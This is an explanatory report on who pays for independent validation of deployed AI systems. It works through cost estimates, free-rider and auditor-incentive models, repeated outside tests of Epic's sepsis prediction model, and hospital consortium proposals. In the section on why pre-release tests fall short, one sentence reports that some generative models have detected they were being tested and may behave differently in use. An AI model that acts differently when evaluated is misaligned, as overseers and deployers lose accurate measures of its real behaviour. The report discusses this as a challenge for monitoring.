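# Who pays for independent external validation of AI systems after deployment

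## What validation after deployment involves, and why it is hard to fund

In external validation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, people independent of the organisation that built it test its performance on data that organisation did not use to build it. Validation after deployment is the same test once the system is in use, for example in a hospital that ranks patients by risk or at an employer that screens job applicants. Rules rarely specify who must pay for the staff and data. Universities, groups of hospitals, taxpayers, employers, insurers, donors and AI companies have each paid for outside checks, on terms that vary considerably and affect what the public gets to learn.

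The organisation that builds an AI system is its developer, and the organisation that uses it on people, such as a hospital or an employer, is its deployer. A company that offers its own chatbot to the public is both. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation".

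In medical statistics, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines internal validation as testing a model on the same patient population it was developed on, for instance by holding back part of the data, and external validation as testing it on new patients from a later period or another place. By this definition, a developer could run an external validation of its own product. A report on who pays for validation therefore also needs to require that the tester be independent of the developer.

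An audit checks a system or a company against stated claims or standards and ends in a reported conclusion. It may include a validation, or it may cover only documents and procedures. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual division: a company does a first-party audit on its own products, a contractual partner does or commissions a second-party audit, and ostensibly independent people do a third-party audit. The labels are not applied consistently. Raji and colleagues classify a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar as third-party, although Facebook engaged a non-profit for it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, classifies contracted work as second-party, which would include the Facebook assessment. Raji and colleagues advise examining the particular arrangement rather than relying on the label.

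### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

A model's accuracy varies from place to place because patients differ. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Overall, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but in a new group of patients, the expected number ranged from 23 to 189. A hospital that knew only the overall figure could not tell whether its own predictions would be four times too high or about half what they should be.

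Measurements differ as well. Researchers trained another model to spot hip fractures on X-rays and scored it by the c-statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The hip model scored 0.78 on held-back images from the same sites. When the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, recent falls and similar traits, and on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the score fell to 0.52. Most of the model's apparent skill had come from patients' traits and how the hospital had handled them, and another hospital may handle patients differently.

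A model can become less accurate over time, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data, it predicted an average mortality of 5.6% at the start of the data in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. It still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so a check of ranking alone would have missed the problem. Using a model can also make its predictions less accurate, because doctors may act on a warning and prevent the death it predicted.

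Developers also change the software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit conclusion about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, may become misleading within days or weeks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes tying each finding to one version of a system in one setting, and reassessing it after an update or a change of use. For example, a test of how well a model drafts emails in one office does not show how well it screens job applicants in another.

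Generative systems add two more complications, according to Rao and colleagues. The same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) names shifts in clinical practice, patient demographics, workflow and user behaviour as causes of problems after release. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that many AI medical devices have been evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, neither of which predicts behaviour in a changing clinic.

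According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and monitoring after release is "rarely funded and even more rarely mandated". When researchers do check, they tend to find worse performance. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep learning studies in which most models did worse on outside data; in almost a quarter of the studies, the drop was larger than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

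### What a validation costs

Validation after deployment has five main costs: staff, data extraction, labels that record the true outcome, computing, and legal work. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) itemises the hours spent at Stanford auditing two models that estimate whether a patient will die within a year. One model came from the health records company Epic and the other from Stanford itself, so only the Epic half was a check on another organisation's product. Across three clinical settings, an audit took 115 person-hours on average. Analysis took 48 hours, asking clinicians for labels took 24, and organising a gift of chocolate for the clinicians took another 24. Calculating the necessary sample size took 15 hours, and an ethics review, which only primary care needed, took 9. The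 clinicians needed very little time to answer. Each audit took eight to ten months from start to finish.

At $100 an hour, 115 hours come to $11,500. The cost was this low partly because Stanford already held its patient records in a common format and hospital employees could pull the data the team lacked. The team also saved time by asking doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one or two years, rather than waiting to see who died. The doctors' answers are a doubtful substitute for actual deaths, because in earlier studies the question identified anywhere from 12% to 93% of the patients who died within a year.

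Expert labels soon become the largest expense when a task requires more than a yes-or-no judgment. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote scoring criteria for the notes of an AI documentation tool. Over five months, they spent 919 hours producing 3,108 usable sets of criteria, at about $29.50 each, or roughly $92,000 in all. A language model wrote such criteria for about two cents a set, and in later experiments its rankings agreed with the clinicians' about as well as before. If that holds elsewhere, labels will get much cheaper, though a validator who uses one AI system to grade another will still need some human labels to check the grader. The companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), also identifies clinician time, rather than computing, as the largest evaluation expense.

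Data preparation can cost more than either. A hypothetical budget from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) for hospitals adopting a sepsis prediction tool includes $120,000 for preparing and cleaning data and $180,000 a year for specialist staff. Validation needs the same records and similar staff, though these figures are for running a tool rather than validating one. Legal costs are harder to estimate. They include privacy agreements, confidentiality terms with the developer and, if the developer objects to outside testing, the risk of a lawsuit or a cancelled account.

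Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At EuroSCORE's 2.8% mortality, a validation would need about 3,600 operations to include 100 deaths. A hospital that did 500 a year would need about seven years, by which time the model would have drifted again. Hospitals can shorten the wait only by combining their data, which requires more contracts.

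Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told a conference in 2024 that he knew of no US health system that could do the validation it needed (Axios, *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024).

### What the validator has to see

With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but nothing more. This is enough to run a face recognition program on a set of photographs and count the errors. It is the cheapest kind of access and often needs no special agreement. But the outsider cannot learn from it how the system performs on the people it is used on, or why it fails. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that evaluators with only black-box access cannot examine many safety properties rigorously, even if they have full control over the design of the test.

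To learn whether a deployed system helps or harms, a validator needs linked records of what the system predicted for each patient or applicant, what the staff did, and what happened next. The deployer usually holds any such records, but Kalkar and colleagues observe that often nobody collects them. At Stanford, Lu and colleagues could not retrieve Epic's past daily predictions and had to work from a single day's scores in each setting. They then lost about a quarter of the doctors' labels in the two hospital settings because those labels matched no Epic score or patient record. With the remaining data, they still found that among cancer inpatients, Epic's model at its higher threshold flagged 28 of the 105 cases in which doctors would not have been surprised by a death within the year.

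The third kind of access is to internal records, which the developer controls. These include training data, version histories, earlier test results, incident reports and interviews with staff. An auditor needs them to check claims about how a company works, such as a claim that it tests every update before release.

A deployer may find that the developer holds even the deployer's own data. Kalkar and colleagues retell the case of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency did not supply credible, complete data on time. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, proposes writing access to documentation and operating data into the purchase contract, while the buyer still has leverage.

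### Why buyers wait for one another

A published validation helps everyone who uses the system, including those who paid nothing toward the validation. Each possible payer therefore does best to wait for someone else to pay, which economists call the free-rider problem.

In an invented example, *N* = 200 hospitals use the same tool. Validating it costs *c* = $150,000, and the result is worth *b* = $20,000 to each hospital because it helps them decide whether to keep the tool and how far to trust it. No hospital will pay for the validation alone, since it would spend $150,000 to gain $20,000. Together, though, the hospitals would gain *N* × *b* = $4 million, more than 26 times the cost. If they split the bill evenly, each would pay $750.

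Not every hospital needs to join. If eight of the 200 split the $150,000 cost, each would pay $18,750 for a validation worth $20,000 to it, and come out $1,250 ahead. The other 192 would pay nothing and come out $20,000 ahead, so every hospital would rather be one of them. A pledge that falls due only if enough others sign solves part of the problem, because each hospital knows its money won't be wasted, but someone still has to organise the pledge and collect the signatures.

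A chain large enough to own eight of the hospitals would pay for the validation itself, and would have no particular reason to publish the results. Real hospital systems seem to follow this pattern. Sanford Health, which has 48 medical centres, has its own analysts validate new AI products before use. Its chief medical officer for virtual care told Axios that the work is very resource-intensive and hardly sustainable for smaller systems.

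The example so far assumes that one result serves all 200 hospitals equally well, but the COVID-19 and EuroSCORE figures suggest otherwise. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation before any hospital starts to use a model. Suppose that $140,000 of the $150,000 cost pays for things every hospital can reuse, such as the study protocol, the analysis code and the agreement with the developer. The other $10,000 pays for work on one hospital's own records, which has to be repeated at each site, and a hospital gets its $20,000 of benefit only after this local check. Covering all 200 hospitals now costs $2.14 million, against the same $4 million of benefit. The scheme is still worthwhile, but each hospital pays $10,700 instead of $750, and it takes 15 hospitals instead of eight for the benefit to exceed the cost.

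In general, if *l* is the local cost and *F* the shared cost, the group gains only when *N* × (*b* − *l*) exceeds *F*. Once *l* reaches *b*, adding members doesn't help. Local costs may be close to that limit. Lu and colleagues estimated that repeating their audit would take 75 hours instead of 115, or about two thirds of the original work. In the invented example, the same proportion would put the local cost near $98,000, almost five times the benefit. Their estimate was for one team repeating its own study largely by hand, and shared software could reduce the work much further, but a joint scheme that leaves the local work as it is will not save its members much. The calculation also has to be redone whenever the developer releases a substantially new version.

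The developer does have enough at stake to pay all of *c* alone. It can recover the money from sales and doesn't have to persuade any other buyer to contribute.

### Why a paid auditor may go easy

In the auditee-pays model, the organisation being audited chooses and pays its own auditor. Concern about this arrangement is old, and Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron are a well-known example of its failure. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, that companies may hesitate to keep auditors who are "truly independent and rigorous" when others offer something more superficial (NTIA, *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem*, 2024).

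Let *V* be the profit the auditor expects from this client in future years, and *p* the extra chance of losing the client after a bad report. Let *D* be the penalty if a false clean report is discovered, counting fines, damages and lost reputation, and *q* the chance of discovery. If the auditor considers only money, it will report candidly only if *p* × *V* is smaller than *q* × *D*.

In another invented example, an auditor expects $200,000 a year in profit from a client for five more years, or $1 million in all. An unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points, so it costs the auditor $600,000 on average. A false clean report has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $3 million, so the expected penalty is $300,000. The auditor therefore does better financially by passing the system, even if it should fail. With the other figures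 fixed, the chance of exposure would have to rise above 20% for an honest report to be more profitable.

| Invented case | Expected loss from candour | Expected penalty for a false clean report | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $600,000 | $300,000 | False clean report |
| Chance of exposure rises to 25% | $600,000 | $750,000 | Candour |
| As above, and the auditor also expects $1 million from consulting for the client | $1,200,000 | $750,000 | False clean report |
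| Starting figures, but an outside body assigns auditors, so *p* falls to 5% | $50,000 | $300,000 | Candour |

A validator has more to lose by being candid when the client is more valuable or more likely to leave. Consulting work makes a client more valuable, which is why Kalkar and colleagues would bar verifiers from selling advice to the companies they assess. Clients are more likely to leave when switching is easy. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another. A validator has less to lose if it has a fixed term that the client cannot cut short, or if a third party appoints it.

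The expected penalty for a false report depends on whether anyone can catch it. Publishing reports and giving a second team access to repeat the test raise the penalty, while confidentiality agreements and legal shields lower it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, one draft US federal bill from June 2026 would protect licensed verifiers of frontier models from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Vague standards also lower the penalty, because nobody can show that a report was false if nobody agreed what a pass meant. But heavier liability can narrow what audits cover. One respondent in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) argued that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, yet many of the important questions about a system in use don't have yes-or-no answers.

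The comparison leaves out conscience and professional pride, which lead many auditors to report a failure at their own expense. It also assumes that false reports are deliberate. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, where well-meaning experts still let expectations affect what they notice, and a valued client is one source of expectations. The comparison also leaves out effort. An auditor who is assigned and paid a flat fee by an outside body has little reason to distort the findings, but also little reason to investigate thoroughly.

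### The four questions

The free-rider problem pushes the cost towards whoever has most at stake, often the developer, and the auditee-pays problem is the price of letting the developer bear it on its own terms. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies now largely control what an evaluation covers, who conducts it, who pays and what becomes public. Adan and colleagues ask for evaluators to control priorities, methods, publication and the continuity of their work. Four questions draw these concerns together, and they apply to any arrangement for paying for validation:

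1. Who pays? The answer includes whether the money will still be there for the next version of the system, and whether the payer loses or gains by a bad result.
2. Who chooses the validator? A company can pay without choosing, if a regulator or a fund makes the appointment, and this removes much of the loss from candour.
3. Who controls the data? A well-funded and independent validator can still learn very little if the deployer keeps no outcome records or the developer will not release its logs.
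4. Who controls publication? An unpublished result does nothing for the other 199 hospitals, and it leaves outsiders with no report to check.

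## A university hospital tests the Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, so hospitals want software that spots sepsis before their doctors do. In 2018 Epic, the health records company whose mortality model Stanford audited, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of hospitals began using it. Little published data existed on how accurate such tools were, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021).

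Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, was one of Epic's customers. For *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues collected the scores the model had produced there for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They then used the same records to identify which patients had developed sepsis. They counted a stay as a sepsis case if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of one another. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

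### Two measures of accuracy, and the false alerts

The researchers found an area under the curve of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients flagged, at every possible alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more sepsis cases but also flags more patients who don't have sepsis. The area under the curve equals the c-statistic from the hip fracture example, so Epic's model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63 times in 100, while random guessing would do so 50 times.

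The figure is easy to mistake for accuracy, as Tech Brew (2021) did when it told readers that the model was "only correct 63% of the time". A program that never raised an alert would have detected no sepsis, but it would still have been correct for 93% of the stays at Michigan.

A model is well calibrated if, when it gives patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them go on to develop the condition. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. EuroSCORE, for example, kept ranking heart patients well while its calibration worsened. Wong, Otles and colleagues judged the Epic model poor at both ranking and calibration.

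Neither measure tells a ward how many alerts to expect. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, which is the share of sepsis cases it flagged, and a specificity of 83%, the share of other patients it left alone. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients have sepsis and 934 do not. The model flags 22 of the 66 and misses the other 44. It also flags 17% of the 934, which comes to 159 false alerts. So of 181 flagged patients, 22 have sepsis, or 12%. (This counts each stay once. The model recalculated its scores every 15 minutes, so one patient could set off several alerts.)

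Doctors had already recognised many of the 22. In the whole study, the model flagged only 183 patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, about 5 per 1,000 stays. Staff would have had to review 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

### When does sepsis begin?

Epic and the researchers had measured sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan authors, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Epic had built a model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition.

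An Epic spokesperson made a similar point in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), saying that sepsis has no single, universally accepted definition and that the current international one, Sepsis-3, did not exist when Epic developed its first model. The point about timing is fair, since Epic's development data came from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, and experts published Sepsis-3 in 2016. But Epic released the model in 2018, two years after the new definition was published.

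A second Michigan team then measured how much the definition mattered. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020 and varied only the cut-off time for counting scores. When they counted every score up to discharge, the area under the curve was 0.87. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it fell to 0.62, close to the 2021 result. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

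Clinicians had begun treatment before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases, so the strictest cut-off matters most to a doctor who wants a warning. Jenna Wiens, who led the work with Kamran, said in a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* that she suspected the model's inputs encode the clinicians' own suspicions. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data about each patient, which could explain part of the fall.

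Epic had two other replies to the 2021 paper. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company objected to the researchers' choice of a low threshold for alerts. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but more missed cases. It would not have changed the area under the curve, 0.63, because that measure covers all thresholds. Kamran and colleagues write that a hospital committee, not the researchers, had set the threshold at 6 for real alerts, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself suggested.

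Epic also told Tech Brew that hospitals must validate and tune the model before using it, which means the hospital pays for validation. But *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial in the same journal as the Michigan paper, warned that more complex models may present "insurmountable barriers to local external validation". More responsibility would then fall on developers to publish how their models perform, or to hand over code and data on request. However, few hospitals have staff who can do what Michigan did, and a developer that publishes its own figures can choose the definition, which in this case changed the result by more than a tenth of the scale.

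### Who paid, and who held the data

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the US government's National Institutes of Health, paid for part of the 2021 study, according to the NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, which gives no amount. The university contributed the time of people already on its payroll. They came from departments such as internal medicine and learning health sciences, and included two registered nurses and a trainee in the university's programme for physician-scientists. Cisco Research, an arm of the network equipment company, helped fund the 2024 study. A team of clinical analysts and engineers checked that study's data extraction by hand.

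Neither team needed anything from Epic. The model had been scoring patients as part of the hospital's normal work, so the researchers "only had to pull the data", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The hospital also held the laboratory results, drug orders and diagnoses, with the time of each, so the researchers had the linked record of predictions, actions and outcomes that validators usually lack.

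A researcher without a hospital could not have done the study. Epic's model runs inside a hospital's record system, and no public website lets outsiders enter a made-up patient and see a score. Epic gives the full details of how it developed the second version only to its customers. Even with a copy of the model, an outsider would have needed thousands of real patient records and an ethics board's approval to use them.

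The same arrangement makes the results hard to check. In a comment under the statistics blog post *Don't trust people selling their methods* (2023), a reader recalled asking the editorial's writers for the test data and receiving only the editorial. The writers worked in California and would not have held Michigan's records, but hospitals seldom release such records to anyone. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the newer version of the model at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), and they state that their ethics board's terms prevent them from sharing the data. Another team can therefore repeat such a study only on other patients in another hospital. If it gets a different answer, it will not know whether the patients or the first team's analysis explain the difference.

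### Other hospitals, and a new version

Differences in patients explain a good deal of the variation in the model's performance. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared how the first version performed at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 15% of cases within a six-hour window in two public emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

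By then Epic had replaced the model. The company told Becker's that it began work on a new one in February 2021 and released it to customers in August 2022. The Michigan paper came out four months after that work began, so it cannot have prompted the redesign unless Epic knew the results beforehand. The new version addresses the main criticisms. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 rather than by billing codes, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients.

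*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. The results supported Epic's own figures for version 2, which were 0.83 to 0.86. Version 2 also did reasonably well on the test that version 1 had failed, which counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Its range on that test was 0.80 to 0.90.

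False alerts are still common. At Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the specificity was again 83%. About 41 in 1,000 encounters involved sepsis, so version 2 would catch 25 of them and raise 163 false alerts. The comparison with 2021 is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently, but version 2 seems to catch nearly twice the share of cases with about as many false alerts. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria within that hour without one. Counting them as misses would lower the share caught from 60% to 42%.

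Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran version 2 of the model silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, before deciding whether to show its scores to doctors (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Across 198,494 encounters, the area under the curve was 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses to grade hospitals, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11% of flagged patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition.

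At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues questioned the usual way of scoring such models. Most researchers use each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never had sepsis. Version 2 scored 0.86 this way. But doctors see alerts as they come. When the team instead checked at each hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, the figure dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for overload, lowered it to 0.53 because an early false alert could block a later true one. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, which may partly explain the low numbers. The four retrained systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues scored 0.75 to 0.86 on a similar measure with a four-hour window.

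Retraining the model at each hospital improves accuracy but complicates validation, because a test of one hospital's version is less informative about another's. In the four-system study, the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss most of its cases or overwhelm its wards with alerts. In the earlier free-rider calculation, these differences raise the local part of the cost and reduce what hospitals gain from sharing.

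### Grants and academic staff time as a source of money

This way of paying gives researchers a high degree of independence, more than most arrangements in which a company pays for its own assessment. The Michigan researchers chose the product, the definition of sepsis and the cut-offs themselves. They published a damaging result about software their own hospital was using, even though the hospital depended on Epic for its records. Epic could dispute the paper but could not stop its publication.

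But the results come late. The first Michigan paper appeared about three years after version 1 went on sale, and the four-system study appeared three and a half years after version 2 went on sale. By August 2025, before that study was out, Epic counted 731 hospitals using version 2. Some of the delay comes from waiting for a hospital to adopt the software, and much of it from analysis, writing and peer review.

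| Test | Version | Last patient data | Published | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | October 2019 | June 2021 | 20 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | December 2020 | February 2024 | 37 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | March 2025 | February 2026 | 11 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | August 2024 | April 2026 | 19 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | October 2024 | June 2026 | 19 |

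Publication also does not oblige anyone to act. Michigan Medicine did not switch its sepsis alerts from version 1 to version 2 until November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers reported that the model missed two thirds of cases. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

Researchers also choose what to test based on their interests and the data they have. Epic's sepsis model has now had at least eight outside tests, counting one in an Ohio emergency department in 2025. It deserves the attention, since Dutta and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. But nobody chose it by listing the AI systems in use and starting with the riskiest, and a product that only small hospitals buy may never be used at a university with the staff to test it. University hospitals also treat sicker patients, and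 in the 2026 study version 2 did worst at the two health systems that each consisted of a single large academic centre. Nobody is checking the model in ordinary community hospitals, and academic tests may make it look worse than it is there.

Repeat tests are also hard to fund and publish, because funders and journals want new work rather than a rerun of last year's test on this year's software. Each later study of the Epic model did something new, such as applying a cut-off at treatment, testing four sites at once, comparing three definitions or counting every alert. Each taught something, but Dutta and colleagues complain that differing definitions make results hard to compare across studies. A hospital that wants to know whether its model has got worse needs the same measurement every few months, and a research grant is poorly suited to funding that. Mass General Brigham's silent trial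 came closer to this kind of testing, because the hospital had a decision to make and its own digital department took part.

Developers can also use the published tests. When a 2026 review raised doubts about sepsis models, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the current version had been "independently validated across four health systems". The researchers who did that validation had advised every hospital to retest the model on its own patients.

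## Hospitals share the cost of checking clinical AI

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report testing at least some of it on their own patients. The figures come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association, which asks whoever knows most about a hospital's computer systems to respond. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota.

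By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, as Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Those hospitals also tested more of what they used:

| Check | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
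| Monitoring after the model goes into use | Not in the survey | 58% | 79% |

A hospital with 40 models that monitors two of them counts towards the 79% but not the 58%. Another 18% did not know whether their hospital monitored its models. The survey did not measure how thorough the checks were, so a quick look at one month's alerts may count as much as a study like Michigan's. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and those that test their models may have been more likely to reply. The testing questions described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* covered only predictive AI. By the 2025 survey, more hospitals used generative AI than predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

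Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those belonging to a larger health system were more likely to test AI locally, and warned of a "growing digital divide", as Healthcare Dive reported. Smaller hospitals are also less likely to have predictive AI. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent ones.

Hospitals that had built their own predictive AI tools were more likely to test their AI than those that used tools from their electronic health record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. But a hospital testing a tool it built is not external validation. Bought software needs external validation more, and 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI used some from their record vendor.

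### What a hospital spends on its own checks

Few hospitals publish the cost of local validation. If each check took the 75 hours that the Stanford team expected for a repeat audit, it would cost $7,500 at $100 an hour. Retesting 100 tools once a year would take 7,500 hours, or about four full-time staff, and cost $750,000. Mara Lederman of Signal1, which sells software for managing hospital AI, described health systems going from 50 tools to 100 to 300. At 300 tools, the annual cost would be $2.25 million. These estimates are rough because a scheduling tool should be easier to check than a mortality model, and some models need checking more than once a year.

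Actual spending may be much higher. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recalled one of the country's best-resourced hospitals spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He did not name the hospital or break down the figure. It covers all AI governance, which can include committees and approvals as well as tests, so it is not the cost of validation alone. But if that hospital cannot afford to add more models, a rural hospital has little chance of doing the work alone.

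### A national network of laboratories

CHAI is a non-profit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and professional societies. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), by three of its board members, proposed that independent laboratories test AI models and issue results that any hospital could use. Anderson expected about 30 labs and promised report cards in a public registry, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

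Each lab would hold patient records from its own part of the country, so a hospital serving mostly urban Black patients could pick a lab with similar patients. The labs would run models on past records, an approach Anderson argued would cost less than clinical trials at several sites. They would mainly test products before a hospital bought them, although the original proposal also called for ongoing assessment.

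Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million to CHAI itself. But when about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024, they were still debating who would pay for the tests. Anderson was telling reporters at the time that two labs would open by the end of the year. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* describes the discussion.

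The attendees agreed that a developer should pay for a test it wanted before applying to the FDA. They disagreed about who should pay when a hospital wanted to know whether a product would work on its own patients. A doctor from a large academic centre thought the hospital should, since hospitals already pay for such tests. Others pointed out that a developer would add the cost to its price, so the hospital would pay either way. But the lab would have to please a different customer in each case. Some attendees worried that a developer who paid would expect a favourable result, and one thought hospitals might pay more to avoid that. The doctor also suggested splitting the bill, with the developer's share growing over time.

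The labs' own finances were also a problem. Health AI ranges from image readers to billing software, and one attendee compared the differences to those between a microwave, a boat and an airplane. A lab might never find enough customers to cover the high cost of learning to test one kind of imaging model, but if it tested everything, it would lack the expertise to do it well.

### Objections from smaller firms and from Washington

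Start-ups and their investors objected that their competitors would host the labs. John Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board and ran the Mayo Clinic Platform, expected major universities to host them. Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz replied that several of the organisations expected to review products ran their own AI incubators, as Reader (2024) reported for Politico. A lab at such a university could delay a rival's product or learn how it worked. Anderson answered that small firms should join CHAI if they wanted a say, and Halamka promised membership fees on a sliding scale.

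The conflict of interest would have remained even with lower fees. CHAI denied that its biggest members would validate their smaller competitors' products, but it expected existing AI companies, health systems and academic centres to run the labs. In Las Vegas, members discussed disclosure, which would have let a start-up know about the conflict but would not have given it another lab to use.

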